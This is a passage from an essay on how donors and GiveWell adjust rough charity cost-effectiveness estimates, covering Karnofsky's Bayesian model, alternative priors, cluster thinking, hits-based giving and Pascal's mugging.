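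His derivation stops at the logarithm of the charity's value, and the last step matters. Let x be the natural logarithm of the claim, measured as a multiple of what the median charity does. Let the prior on the logarithm have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let s be the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm. The normal formula then gives a posterior mean of x/(1 + s²) and a variance of s²/(1 + s²) for the logarithm. Turning that mean back into an ordinary number would give the median value, and a donor who maximises expected value needs the average. For a log-normal distribution the average is exp(mean + variance/2), so

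adjusted value = exp[x/(1 + s²) + s²/(2(1 + s²))]

Kaas made this correction, crediting Guy Srinivasan, and argued that it weakened Karnofsky's conclusion. How much it weakens it depends on the error.

If s stays at 1, the adjusted value is exp(x/2 + 1/4), or about 1.28 times the square root of the claim, so it grows without limit as the claim grows. A mugger can get the donor to expect a benefit a thousand times the median by claiming one about 600,000 times the median.

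If the error grows with the claim, so that s equals x, the adjusted value is exp[(x² + 2x)/(2(x² + 1))]. This peaks at about 2.25 when x is 1.62, a claim of about five times the median. For larger claims it falls back toward the prior's own average, e^(1/2) or about 1.65, so a sufficiently large claim has almost no effect.

| Claim, as a multiple of the median charity | Adjusted value, error fixed (s = 1) | Adjusted value, error growing (s = x) |
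|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 12.8 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 1.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,284 | 1.77 |

Both columns use the same prior, so the difference between them comes entirely from the error. Karnofsky told Kaas that he had run a log-normal version with the correct average and that the results hardly changed. That agrees with the last column, but it would not hold for an estimate whose error stayed fixed.

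An error with s = 1 means that about two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of 2.7 of the truth, however large the estimate. With s = x, a claim of 100 has a likely range of 1 to 10,000, and a claim of a million has a likely range of 1 to a trillion. Karnofsky defended something like the second assumption by saying that if he had calculated that mosquito nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake immediately. I find this persuasive for back-of-the-envelope calculations and for a mugger's claims, but less so for the asteroid programme, whose large figure comes from a fairly well-known rate of impacts and a known budget.

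### Barry's numbers

The width of the prior can matter as much as its shape. David Barry, who was affiliated with neither GiveWell nor Giving What We Can, tried to reconstruct their disagreement in a comment on the first GiveWell article. He started from a rough published estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm disease. He then asked what the median cost would be, assuming that costs follow a log-normal distribution and that the $100 figure describes a charity at the edge of the top 5%, which is 1.65 standard deviations better than the median.

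Barry concluded that the prior was very important. He guessed that Giving What We Can would say the middle 95% of charities span a tenfold range in cost-effectiveness. One standard deviation is then a quarter of an order of magnitude, and the typical charity saves a life for about $260. He took GiveWell to believe that the range is ten-thousandfold. One standard deviation is then a whole order of magnitude, and the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500.

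These figures are medians, though he called them expectations. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible on average should look at average lives saved per dollar, which gives very different results.

| Range covered by the middle 95% of charities | Cost per life at the median charity (Barry) | Dollars per expected life, charity chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $260 | $220 |
| 100-fold | $670 | $340 |
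| 1,000-fold | $1,700 | $390 |
| 10,000-fold | $4,500 | $320 |

The large differences in Barry's column nearly disappear in the last column. A wider spread makes the typical charity worse, but it also makes the best charities so good that they raise the average. In the widest case, about three-quarters of the expected lives come from the top 5% of charities. Someone who believes the spread is that wide has a strong reason to research charities before giving, because a typical one is so much worse than the average.

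### Power-law priors

A log-normal prior still makes very large values extremely rare. Under a power-law, or Pareto, prior, the probability that a charity does at least X good falls as 1/X^α, where α is a constant. With α = 1.5, a charity a hundred times better is a thousand times rarer, however large X is.

If the error in the logarithm has a fixed standard deviation s, the adjusted value for large claims is the claim multiplied by exp[−(α − ½)s²]. With α = 1.5 and s = 1, that factor is 0.37. The donor therefore keeps 37% of a claim whether it is modest or astronomical, which protects her from a mugger no better than the 99.99% discount did.

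Karnofsky believed that most power laws would support his conclusion anyway. In the comments on the follow-up article, he proposed testing whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, which for a power law means that α is greater than 1. He said he had not proved that this test works. It does work when the error is as large as the claim, because the adjusted value of a huge claim then returns to the prior's average if α is above 1 and grows without limit if α is 1 or less. But with a fixed proportional error, passing the test isn't enough, as the 37% example shows.

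A prior that fails the test has no finite average, so even an action the donor knows nothing about has infinite expected value. Karnofsky took such implications as a reason to reject these priors. Kaas objected that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that people cannot choose it for the decisions it leads to. He noted that some natural priors fail the test. Solomonoff induction, for example, gives more probability to hypotheses that a short computer program can describe. A few symbols are enough to describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so its probability is far greater than one in 3↑↑↑↑3.

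In *On Priors* (2016), Michael Dickens shows how much the choice of prior matters for existential risk. He applied both kinds of prior to rough estimates for several causes, setting the value of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, at 1. He measured the errors in his estimates in orders of magnitude, along with σ, the standard deviation of his log-normal priors.

| Cause | Raw estimate | Error | Power law, α = 1.5 | Power law, α = 3 | Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | Log-normal, σ = 1.5 |
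|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | 11 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 10 |
| Animal advocacy | 20,000 | 0.8 | 743 | 34 | 16 | 2,231 |
| AI safety | 10⁴⁰ | 2 | 6 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 225 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The four priors give similar results for mosquito nets. For AI safety, their results differ by 28 orders of magnitude, even though the estimate and its error are the same. The log-normal figures are medians, but using averages would not change the comparison much; the 225 would become about 420.

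Dickens chose the log-normal prior with σ = 0.5 partly because the power law with α = 3 implied that a dollar for AI safety was worth as much as $94 quadrillion for GiveDirectly, which he could not believe. He admitted that picking a prior by its results begs the question a bit. He also admitted in a footnote that he had at first counted the same problem twice. He had set the AI error at four orders of magnitude, partly because he expected such estimates to be too high, but the prior already corrected for high estimates. The wider error would have cut the 225 to about 4.

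Commenting on Dickens's essay, Shulman objected to fixing the prior's shape in advance, since no evidence can then show that the shape is wrong. He recommended spreading belief over several shapes and letting evidence shift the weights. Under this approach, if the estimate's error is held fixed, a donor who gives a power law even a small weight will end up relying on it for very large estimates, because a power law gives such estimates a much higher probability than a log-normal does.

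A commenter on *How much do you believe your results*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argued that an estimate needs heavy adjustment only if its errors are about as large as the spread of true values, which is almost never the case if the true values have a fat-tailed distribution. This is reasonable when errors are modest and normally distributed. But a calculation that multiplies several guesses can be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and then the errors have a fat tail too.

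### The all-or-nothing model

Kaas avoided the question of the prior's shape by considering only two possibilities for an existential risk estimate. Either the reasoning is right and the charity does the estimated good, E, or the reasoning fails completely and the charity does no good. If the reasoning has probability p of being right, the expected value is pE.

He compared this with aid that saves a life for $1,000. By his rough figures, a $100 million asteroid programme had saved an expected 10,000 people now alive, or one for every $10,000, so it beats aid only if we give some weight to future generations. For AI he used a much more favourable estimate of eight lives per dollar. He calculated that, even counting only people alive today, aid would do better only if p were below about one in 10,000.

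That hurdle is higher than it sounds, because p should vary with E. In Kaas's own example, the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars follows a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 10. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, which is roughly what aid charities claim, and one in a million saves at least 100,000, which is what he supposes existential risk charities claim. Since such a charity does a hundred times as much good as aid, a 1% chance of having found one is enough to match aid that certainly works. Raising that chance from one in a million to 1% requires evidence that favours the claim by about 10,000 to 1.

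Kaas thought this possible, because most of the million charities are obviously not candidates and knowing what a charity is trying to do is enough to rule out a great many. He compared it to meeting an acquaintance in a foreign country, where the prior odds against its being that person may be billions to one, but a good look is enough to identify them. However, a good look at a face is much stronger evidence than an argument that a charity will change the course of history, and a charity can have exactly the right aim and still achieve nothing.

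The all-or-nothing model probably fits the mugger better than any bell curve. Ord said in 2011 that the correct distribution for the mugger's case is not log-normal, though he left out his reasons as off-topic. One likely reason is that the mugger is either lying or telling the truth. If he is lying, his number carries no information, and the true benefit is very unlikely to be half or twice that number. The donor has to decide how quickly p falls as the promise grows. If p falls faster than E rises, pE shrinks and she can keep her money, but if p falls more slowly, the mugger gets it. This is Karnofsky's test again, and in this model she can't settle it from the size of the estimate's error.

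### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied to Kaas in the comments on the essay. He agreed with its title and said he always had. He thought the adjustment rules out only a charity that relies on an argument like the mugger's and gives no strong argument that it can make a difference. A vast possible benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. GiveWell's research on new causes already treated global catastrophic risks as a priority, as the philosopher Nick Beckstead noted in the same discussion.

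He then said that his prior was over how good an action is relative to other possible actions, and denied that his model gave an extremely low probability to any particular event. Suppose a donor estimates that action A has one chance in ten billion of saving 10³⁰ lives, and action B has a 50% chance of saving one. By these estimates, A is 2 × 10²⁰ times as good as B. She can doubt this and still think it possible to save 10³⁰ lives, because she may have overestimated A's chance of success, underestimated what B could do, or left out some of the consequences of either.

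Karnofsky suspected that people often leave out flow-through effects, the indirect benefits that arise when people who are helped go on to help others. If saving one life through B also has one chance in a trillion of leading to the same 10³⁰ lives, A is only 100 times as good as B. Beckstead argued that this also answers the Charity Doomsday Argument, because if ordinary actions shape the far future, humanity can have a great future without any one charity being vastly better than the rest.

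Kaas conceded that, with such effects included, the gap was no longer astronomical, but his own rough calculation still left a large one. He supposed that a poor country of 100 million people brings forward the settlement of space by a month, so saving one person there brings it forward by about 25 milliseconds. Even a year's delay would lose only about one part in several billion of humanity's potential. Aid would do as much for the future as a billion-dollar programme to reduce existential risk only if the programme's chance of preventing a disaster were as low as about one in several trillion. The calculation covers only speed, and Karnofsky believed that faster development also makes extinction less likely, but he put no number on this in his reply. Without that number, flow-through effects are a good reason to distrust enormous ratios, but they don't show which kind of charity is better.

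Kaas had also treated very low probabilities as a sign of overconfidence. Karnofsky thought this confused a low probability with high confidence that something is false. If someone is about to pick a whole number at random between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, a listener must give some numbers a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. When the speaker announces one of those numbers, the listener immediately thinks it more likely than not, so the low probability did not make the listener closed-minded. Karnofsky is correct, but the example works because the announcement is very strong evidence. In the normal model with an error as large as the estimate, the evidence for X over 0 is never stronger than 1.65 to 1. An open-minded donor would need better evidence than that model allows for, such as many independent estimates.

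Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, restated the position and said that critics had made too much of the normal curve's thin tails. He compared his prior to a view about a naive investor who makes a hundred purchases. A few may gain enormously, yet each can have a negative expected value when bought. Similarly, a philanthropist can believe that some projects will turn out extraordinarily well and still doubt that anyone can pick them in advance. This accounts for many historical successes, perhaps including the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which Shulman had also cited, but it accounts less well for vaccination, since donors can know beforehand that vaccines are cheap and effective.

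He also gave an example with fat tails in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014), which he wrote with help from Jacob Steinhardt. Alice is considering putting $1,000 into a friend's smartphone start-up. She calculates that the stake will be worth $20,000 in five years, but she could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000 either way. She also has two other estimates, both with fat-tailed distributions: $1,454, based on the record of similar investors, and $500, based on the opinions of two friends. Combining all three gives a median of $960. If she had instead calculated $10⁵⁰, with correspondingly greater uncertainty, the median would have been $896. If she had calculated $20,000 but with much better support, the median would have been $6,569.

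Karnofsky used medians because fat tails produced unrealistically high averages. Using medians is awkward in an argument about expected value, but the two fat-tailed distributions fall off with the square of the return, which is fast enough to pass his test. The average should therefore also stay finite when Alice's calculation becomes almost worthless. The example supports his claim that a very rough estimate can be ignored even if the prior isn't thin-tailed.

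I think Karnofsky is right about that, and Kaas is right that the 2011 model gives no general reason to reject existential risk charities. If an estimate's error is about as large as the estimate, a normal prior, a log-normal prior and any power law with α above 1 all lead a donor to disregard a large enough claim. But someone has to judge how rough the estimate is, and people can reasonably disagree about that when a charity has real evidence behind its figures. They can't settle that disagreement with the formula. Even people who agreed on the estimate and its error could, in Dickens's calculations, value AI safety work at anything from 225 to 6 × 10³⁰ times a cash transfer, depending on their prior.

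The result is also weaker against the mugger than it first appears, because Karnofsky preferred priors and errors that let him refuse the mugger and held it against the alternatives that they didn't. In the follow-up article, he said the model illustrated views he had held before he had any mathematics for them.

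## Deciding without a formula: cluster thinking, GiveWell's practice and hits-based giving

Karnofsky never expected donors to run his formula on real charities. In the 2011 GiveWell article, he argued that an explicit calculation can rarely make the adjustment well, because the formula requires a prior, which must be based on a group of comparable cases. A donor could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities, or with everything people do to help others, and it is unclear which comparison is right. Karnofsky believed that his mind drew on many such groups at once. He expected a prior based only on what he could name and justify to be less accurate than his gut feeling. He therefore relied on rules of thumb, and later described a broader style of reasoning he called cluster thinking.

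### The rules of thumb of 2011

Karnofsky's first rule was that a larger request needs more evidence. Someone who gives a lot of money, time or effort to one project gives up whatever else she would have done with it, so the project has to be better than that alternative. His prior was his sense of how much his actions usually achieve. He also asked how much of the variation between estimates came from real differences and how much from error. If estimates for a set of charities vary a thousandfold, but each could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, a donor can learn very little from their ranking.

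He put much more weight on a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis supported it. He was wary of arguments that conflict with common sense unless the evidence was strong, because he thought their conclusions were probably far outside his prior. He also had a sceptical prior about charity, because in his experience, the longer GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unjustified optimism it found.

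Some donors claimed to have such weak priors that they could take rough estimates more or less literally. Karnofsky thought they were ignoring what they knew, because anyone who has seen the results of their own actions has some idea of what actions achieve. Even a vague prior matters when the estimate is vaguer than the prior.

Nobody else can check an intuitive prior. Karnofsky admitted that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe, and that formulas are appealing because outsiders can test them for consistency. He hoped that discussing his intuitions openly would provide a check instead. Discussion is a weaker safeguard than a formula, because critics can disagree with an intuition but can't show where it contains an error.

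Chris Smith, the former GiveWell analyst behind the Coverage Critic article on the optimizer's curse, objected to calling this process Bayesian at all. He called Bayesian adjustment a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that depends on something people don't usually have. Smith grew up among evangelical Christians who told him to look for answers in the Bible, which was clear about whether to worship other gods but not about whether to start a business. He argued that Bayesian adjustment similarly gives little guidance to philanthropists who lack the past results it needs.

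He showed how arbitrary the inputs can be by estimating the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a working brain, in his lifetime. He first guessed 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and then compromised on 1 in 1,000. An expected-value calculation uses a guess like this in the same way as the known odds of a coin toss.

Smith agreed that donors should take their intuitions seriously. But he pointed out that anyone who can draw a prior can do the calculation, however badly justified the drawing is, and he suspected that Karnofsky had no such distribution in mind. Karnofsky could have replied that he had said only that people can rarely do the calculation *reasonably*. A person may judge well and still be unable to write down all the reasons for the judgement. But Smith's objection still matters, because although the formula shows that a large, unsupported claim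 should count for almost nothing under certain assumptions, it doesn't show that anyone's gut feeling follows those assumptions.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky defended his approach with less mathematics. A sequence thinker uses one model of the world. She breaks a decision into questions, makes her best guess on each, and accepts whatever the guesses jointly imply. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, some of them crude, such as whether the plan resembles others that turned out badly. She notes which option each perspective favours, then weights each perspective by its robustness, meaning how little she expects further investigation to change its conclusion. An argument that isn't robust therefore gets only limited weight, however large the benefit it implies.

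Karnofsky compared the two styles using a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, and one that does basic research to improve the odds that humans eventually colonise space. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar. For the vaccine charity, she divides the reduction in a child's risk of death by the cost of vaccinating that child. For the space charity, she multiplies the increase in the probability of colonisation by the number of lives she thinks colonisation is worth, then divides by the charity's budget. She then lowers both estimates to allow for her doubts.

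| Reason for the cut | Vaccine charity | Space charity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain figures | 50% | 95% |
| Doubts about the organisation | 50% | 75% |
| Experts seem to favour the vaccine charity | none | 80% |
| Charities like the vaccine charity have better records | none | 95% |
| Share of the original estimate that remains | 25% | 0.0125% |

After these cuts, the vaccine charity keeps a share of its original estimate 2,000 times as large as the share the space charity keeps. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which is quite possible when the estimate counts everyone who might ever live in space. If it was 200 billion times as high, the space charity's reduced estimate is still 100 million times the vaccine charity's. A large enough estimate can outweigh these cuts, however cautious they look, just as it can outweigh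 the 99.99% discount.

The cluster thinker considers the same facts. She counts the vaccine calculation heavily in the vaccine charity's favour, because it probably isn't badly wrong, and the space calculation only slightly in the space charity's favour. The vaccine charity also seems better run, has more support from experts and belongs to a group with a better record. Karnofsky didn't assign numbers, but suppose she gives the vaccine calculation four points, the other three considerations two points each, and the space calculation one point. The vaccine charity wins 10 to 1. The score stays the same whether the space charity claims to be 10 times better or 100,000 times better, though a more reliable estimate could earn it more points.

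Capping an argument's weight penalizes exaggeration less than the 2011 formula does when the error is as large as the claim. Under that formula, exaggerating a claim eventually lowers the adjusted estimate, whereas under a cap it only stops adding weight. Karnofsky also proposed a safeguard he called "regression to normality", demanding more robust support for an argument as its practical implications become stranger.

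Cluster thinking doesn't automatically turn an uncertain probability into a very small one, and it doesn't reject a probability just for being small. Karnofsky said that both styles lead to the same answer when an expected-value calculation is robust enough. A cluster thinker could therefore buy a ticket in the fair draw with ten million tickets, where she knows the odds exactly.

One of his reasons for expecting cluster thinking to produce better decisions was that a single wrong input can make the result of a long chain of estimates badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, by listing ten conditions for it to work and giving each a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of those probabilities should really be 1 in 100,000, the final figure is at least 50,000 times too high. Forgetting a condition has a similar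 effect, always making the plan look more likely to work than it is.

Karnofsky also thought that good forecasters work more like cluster thinkers. He cited the election forecaster Nate Silver, who worries when his forecasts differ sharply from his competitors'. If one component of a forecasting system disagreed with the others by a factor of ten billion, its designers would suspect a coding error. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because election results can teach forecasters how much weight to give each method, while a donor choosing between vaccines and space research gets no such feedback.

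In another of Karnofsky's examples, a drunk person works out that jumping from a height has a high expected value. He can't rely on discounting the conclusion, because he would choose the discount with the same impaired judgement. He would be safer with a firm limit on how much any unusual argument can influence him. Karnofsky accepted that the comparison applies less to people who reason unusually well, but thought it was easy for people to overestimate how well they reason.

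Karnofsky did not resolve how a donor should assign points like those in the vaccine example. If experts prefer the vaccine charity because similar charities have good records, the donor has counted one reason twice. She could also divide the case for space research into five arguments and give each a point. The result depends on how she separates the perspectives and how much she trusts each one, and cluster thinking has no rule for either. It also makes her disregard differences in scale that may be real. Karnofsky acknowledged that it can give one charity's better management the same weight as another's goal being 200 billion times as important.

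Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it exposes assumptions to criticism and leads people to ideas they would reject if they followed conventional wisdom. He used it to explore a subject and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He also admitted that he had underrated several arguments he later considered extremely important, including the case for helping people in poor countries before people in rich ones and some views about the worst global catastrophic risks. He had taken them for naive chains of logic until he learned how much work lay behind them. A cluster thinker can change her mind in this way, but these examples also show that Karnofsky's limits on the weight of any one argument had been too strict for some very large questions.

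### How GiveWell uses its models now

In 2014 GiveWell rated charities on several criteria, using something close to a scale from poor to excellent, and effectively limited how much any one criterion could count. Cost-effectiveness calculations are more prominent now. In guidance updated in September 2026, GiveWell describes them as the most important single input into its grant recommendations. It also calls the figures extremely rough and says people should not take them literally.

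GiveWell compares each programme with giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. Since May 2026 it has looked for programmes that do at least six times as much good per dollar. The threshold was about ten times in 2025, and GiveWell lowers it when it expects to have more money. GiveWell uses its cost-effectiveness models mainly to check whether a programme clears this threshold, and doesn't rely on them to rank the programmes above it. When two estimates are close, it gives heavy weight to other factors, such as an organisation's track record.

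The benchmark shows how much an estimate can change. Until November 2025, GiveWell based it on the cash transfers of the charity GiveDirectly. By then, new research had led GiveWell to conclude that those transfers were three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. GiveWell's estimates for bed nets are uncertain too. In a 2023 example for Uganda, it estimated that nets were 18 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, but thought there was a one-in-four chance that the true figure was below 7.

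GiveWell handles most of this uncertainty by adjusting individual inputs. It takes the trial results for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value, because the trials were good and broadly agreed. It counts 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, because the trials may be weaker and the biology is less clear. The main deworming study found that adult earnings rose by about a tenth. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, and so assumes a gain of about 1.4%, because no other study has replicated the result and the measured effects on schooling seem too small to explain it.

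These discounts are roughly Bayesian, but GiveWell doesn't write down a prior distribution for each input. It adjusts inputs because its staff have better intuitions about how much deworming could plausibly raise someone's income than about how cost-effective a deworming programme should be. This partly answers Karnofsky's worry about reference classes, since a narrower question is easier to compare with past cases. But adjusting the inputs of one model is still sequence thinking, as his 2014 article uses the term. GiveWell applies cluster thinking afterwards, when it asks whether experts it trusts like the programme, whether the explanation of how it works is convincing, and whether the people running it are competent. It sometimes considers the answers separately instead of converting them into numbers, and it says it has no settled way of weighing them.

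GiveWell has also found inputs that it failed to adjust. To estimate how well mosquitoes resist the insecticide on bed nets, it averaged very noisy laboratory tests within each country. It therefore estimated that resistance reduced the nets' effect by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. GiveWell concluded that the difference was probably mostly noise and could have steered money away from Chad.

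Nobody can easily tell whether the discounts are the right size. GiveWell acknowledges that it doesn't observe the true effect of deworming on income, so it can't say whether 13% is too low or too high. Adjusting inputs also can't correct a model that leaves out something important. But GiveWell does pay to learn more. Its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* reports that 18 of its 2025 grants, worth about $39 million, were specifically for gathering information that could improve later decisions. That is about 9% of the $418 million in grants that it committed that year, a total reported in its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Karnofsky had complained in 2011 that people who take estimates literally have little reason to investigate them. These grants show that an organisation can base its decisions largely on its estimates and still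 pay to test them.

### Deworming as a test case

GiveWell's *Raffles, Deworming, and Statistics* explains the decision to fund deworming with a raffle for a $10,000 car. Each of the 500 tickets costs $10 and has an expected value of $20, so a ticket is a good buy even though the buyer will almost certainly win nothing. GiveWell thinks deworming most likely has little or no effect on people's livelihoods. But treatment is so cheap that a small chance of a large effect often puts the programme above the funding threshold.

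If the income gain in the study were either completely real or completely absent, GiveWell's 13% would be the probability that it is real. This is only a rough reading, because the true effect could lie somewhere in between, but it suggests that GiveWell funds programmes with fairly long odds despite its reputation for demanding proof.

In 2022 GiveWell removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported that GiveWell still considered them highly cost-effective but was too uncertain about their impact to keep them on the list. Evidence Action, which runs Deworm the World, told its supporters that GiveWell's list would now emphasise "surer bets" and give more weight to confidence in a charity's impact than to the possible size of that impact. GiveWell believed individual donors might prefer more certainty. It created a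 separate All Grants Fund for programmes that may have a higher expected value but a greater risk of achieving nothing.

Leaving deworming off the list went beyond the Bayesian adjustment. GiveWell had already discounted the evidence for deworming, and the discounted estimate still looked good, so the change catered to donors who dislike risk, a preference that Karnofsky said he did not share. GiveWell has since encouraged donors to accept more of that risk, and in 2026 it recommended that they give to the All Grants Fund. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) states that 71% of its funding, or $303 million, went to programmes other than those of its top charities.

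GiveWell has become less interested in deworming for other reasons. When GiveWell (2025) recommended a further $1.4 million for Deworm the World, it said deworming was no longer a high priority. The grants took up a lot of staff time for relatively small sums, and GiveWell had little confidence that continued treatment was cost-effective. In Kenya, the share of children with soil-transmitted worms had fallen from about 32% in 2012 to about 6% in 2021–22. GiveWell assumed in its model that without its support the risk of infection would be as high as before treatment began, which probably made continued treatment look more cost-effective than it was. GiveWell planned to end its support in Kenya and Pakistan but continue in Nigeria, where worms were still fairly common.

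GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) examined about $10 million in grants it had directed since 2013 to help Indian states treat more children. According to government figures, coverage rose from about 55% to 80% three years after the help began. If the grants caused all of that increase, they did about 25 times as much good as the benchmark. GiveWell's best guess was 8 times, with a middle range of 2 to 16, because coverage might have risen anyway and the data sources conflicted. GiveWell said it would make the grants again. But the review kept the model's existing assumptions about adult income, so it tested whether more children took the pills, not whether the pills raised their incomes as adults.

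### Hits-based giving

In April 2016 Karnofsky set out a policy for Open Philanthropy that seems to discard much of his earlier advice. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for much of the good and make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund projects with more than a 90% chance of failing if their expected value was high enough.

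Karnofsky's main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. American conservatives spent heavily for years to change the legal profession, with no way of knowing whether they would succeed. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. He also argued that philanthropists are unusually free to take such risks, because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to voters.

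He then listed sound principles that he thought a funder seeking hits should not follow. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence or a high probability of success. It would not defer to experts, although it would worry if no expert agreed with it. It would not avoid controversy, and it did not expect to be able to justify every decision fully in writing. He dropped the demand for strong evidence because producing such evidence usually takes a long and well-funded effort. A funder that insists on it will mostly support ideas that others have already explored and paid for, where its own money is less likely to matter.

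Karnofsky wanted deep knowledge rather than proof. In his ideal grant, a trusted specialist was excited about a person with an unusual idea and had already thought carefully about the objections to it. Open Philanthropy would compare the best plausible result with the worst and check whether other funders had good reasons for staying away. It would also leave decisions to as few people as possible, because he thought compromises among many people rarely produce extraordinary results.

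Much of this is consistent with what Karnofsky wrote in 2011. He was risk-neutral then too, so he did not object to a 90% chance of failure in itself. A funder who makes fifty independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 99.5% chance of at least one success, whereas fifty tickets in the ten-million-ticket draw would give her a 1 in 200,000 chance of winning. Even a lack of formal evidence need not rule out a grant, because his notion of robustness was broader than proof from trials. For example, someone who has studied a subject for years and heard all the main objections may hold a view that further investigation would hardly change.

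Hits-based giving is also consistent with the formula if neglected, early-stage projects differ enormously in how much good they do. That is an empirical assumption, and a few famous successes are weak evidence for it.

Other parts of the 2016 policy are harder to reconcile with the earlier rules. In 2011 Karnofsky distrusted arguments that conflicted with common sense, but by 2016 he expected the best ideas to sound strange. He had also wanted several unrelated lines of support, yet he now accepted that Open Philanthropy would sometimes back grants that people close to it strongly favoured and few others did. He acknowledged the danger, noting that he shared a house with people who had similar interests, but said that excluding his friends as advisers would deprive him of some of the opinions he valued most. Open Philanthropy would disclose such ties to its decision-makers and look for opposing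 views. But the agreement of ten friends who have read the same arguments is much weaker evidence than that of ten strangers, because their opinions, like correlated estimates, add little to one another.

He had also objected in 2011 that taking estimates literally would give charities no reason to be open. By 2016 he thought requiring staff to persuade outsiders would push them toward grants that are easy to explain. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to publish its main reasons and doubts, but said it had thought too much about some subjects, such as AI risk, to document everything. He conceded that its explanations, unlike GiveWell's, would not always give a sceptical reader enough reason to trust it.

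Hits-based giving therefore keeps GiveWell's 2011 goal and applies it where strong evidence is unavailable, but it gives up some of the protection against self-deception that the earlier rules provided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the specialists' judgement is. Coefficient Giving supports both approaches with its own money, as it also made the $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's work that GiveWell announced in 2026.

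### The current version, and how often hits occur

Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy is more cautious. Karnofsky had suspected that much of the best philanthropy would fail, whereas Coefficient Giving now expects that some grants will have no impact, many will do about as well as predicted, and a few will account for a disproportionate share of the good. It still doesn't require conventional proof, but it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and outputs that others can understand. It also looks for people with strong track records. Its staff forecast the chances of success and later check the forecasts.

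It has also partly returned to the 2011 preference for better-supported options. It treats the likely optimism of its models and the real costs of failed bets as practical reasons to favour safer grants. This argument is narrower than Karnofsky's, which applies even to unbiased estimates. Coefficient Giving points out that uncertainty doesn't always mean the true value is lower than the estimate. That is true of a grant chosen at random, but a funder who picks the most promising grants is exposed to the optimizer's curse.

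The value of hits-based giving then depends on how often the hits come. Suppose that the $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths really has a 2% chance. Its expected value is then 100 deaths prevented, and the grant that certainly prevents 500 is five times as good. A funder would find it hard to notice the mistake, because even twenty failures in a row would be only moderate evidence of it. Such a run would happen 12% of the time if the chance of success were 10%, and 67% of the time if it were 2%.

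Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, sympathised with the approach but worried that, without skilful selection, it could amount to giving at random. The average project would then probably do less good than the best charities already known. He also wondered whether the famous successes were a few among many more forgotten failures. Karnofsky had already responded to this concern in a footnote, saying that his examples came from a fairly small group of prominent philanthropists. That limits how many funders he could have chosen from, but it doesn't show how many failed projects each of them funded.

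Wildeford proposed adding up the good done by the ten largest foundations' biggest hits between 1975 and 2000, then dividing the total by everything those foundations had spent. He offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, to anyone who would do the research. The project ended in August 2017 because most of the foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that existed usually began after 2000.

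Even complete records might not have settled the matter, because one success can dominate the total. If the Green Revolution did save a billion lives, it would make up for two million failed grants of $1 million each, assuming each grant could have prevented 500 deaths elsewhere. The average return on philanthropy would then depend almost entirely on how much of the credit belongs to the Rockefeller Foundation rather than to the governments, scientists and farmers who also took part.

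Coefficient Giving now has apparent hits of its own. It was an early supporter of David Baker's work on protein design, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also funded campaigns against cages for hens, which Wildeford suggested in 2016 might become a hit if companies kept their promises. By Coefficient Giving's count, the campaigns have won commitments from more than 2,700 companies and improve the lives of over 250 million birds a year. It also lists disappointments, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness that secured little of the public money it sought, and research on genetically altering mosquitoes that has not yet saved any lives. To establish a success rate, Coefficient Giving would have to publish results for all its grants rather than a selection, including what each one cost and what would probably have happened without it.

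## What makes an argument a Pascal's mugging

Few people would call a fair lottery with ten million tickets a Pascal's mugging, even though a ticket, like the mugger's threat, combines a small chance with a large payoff. Critics use the term for several different faults, and an argument can have one without the others. Yudkowsky coined the term for a narrower, more technical problem.

### Yudkowsky's original problem

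In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to an agent that formed its beliefs by Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses that a short computer program can describe. A hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a probability of about 1/2^K, so one that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million.

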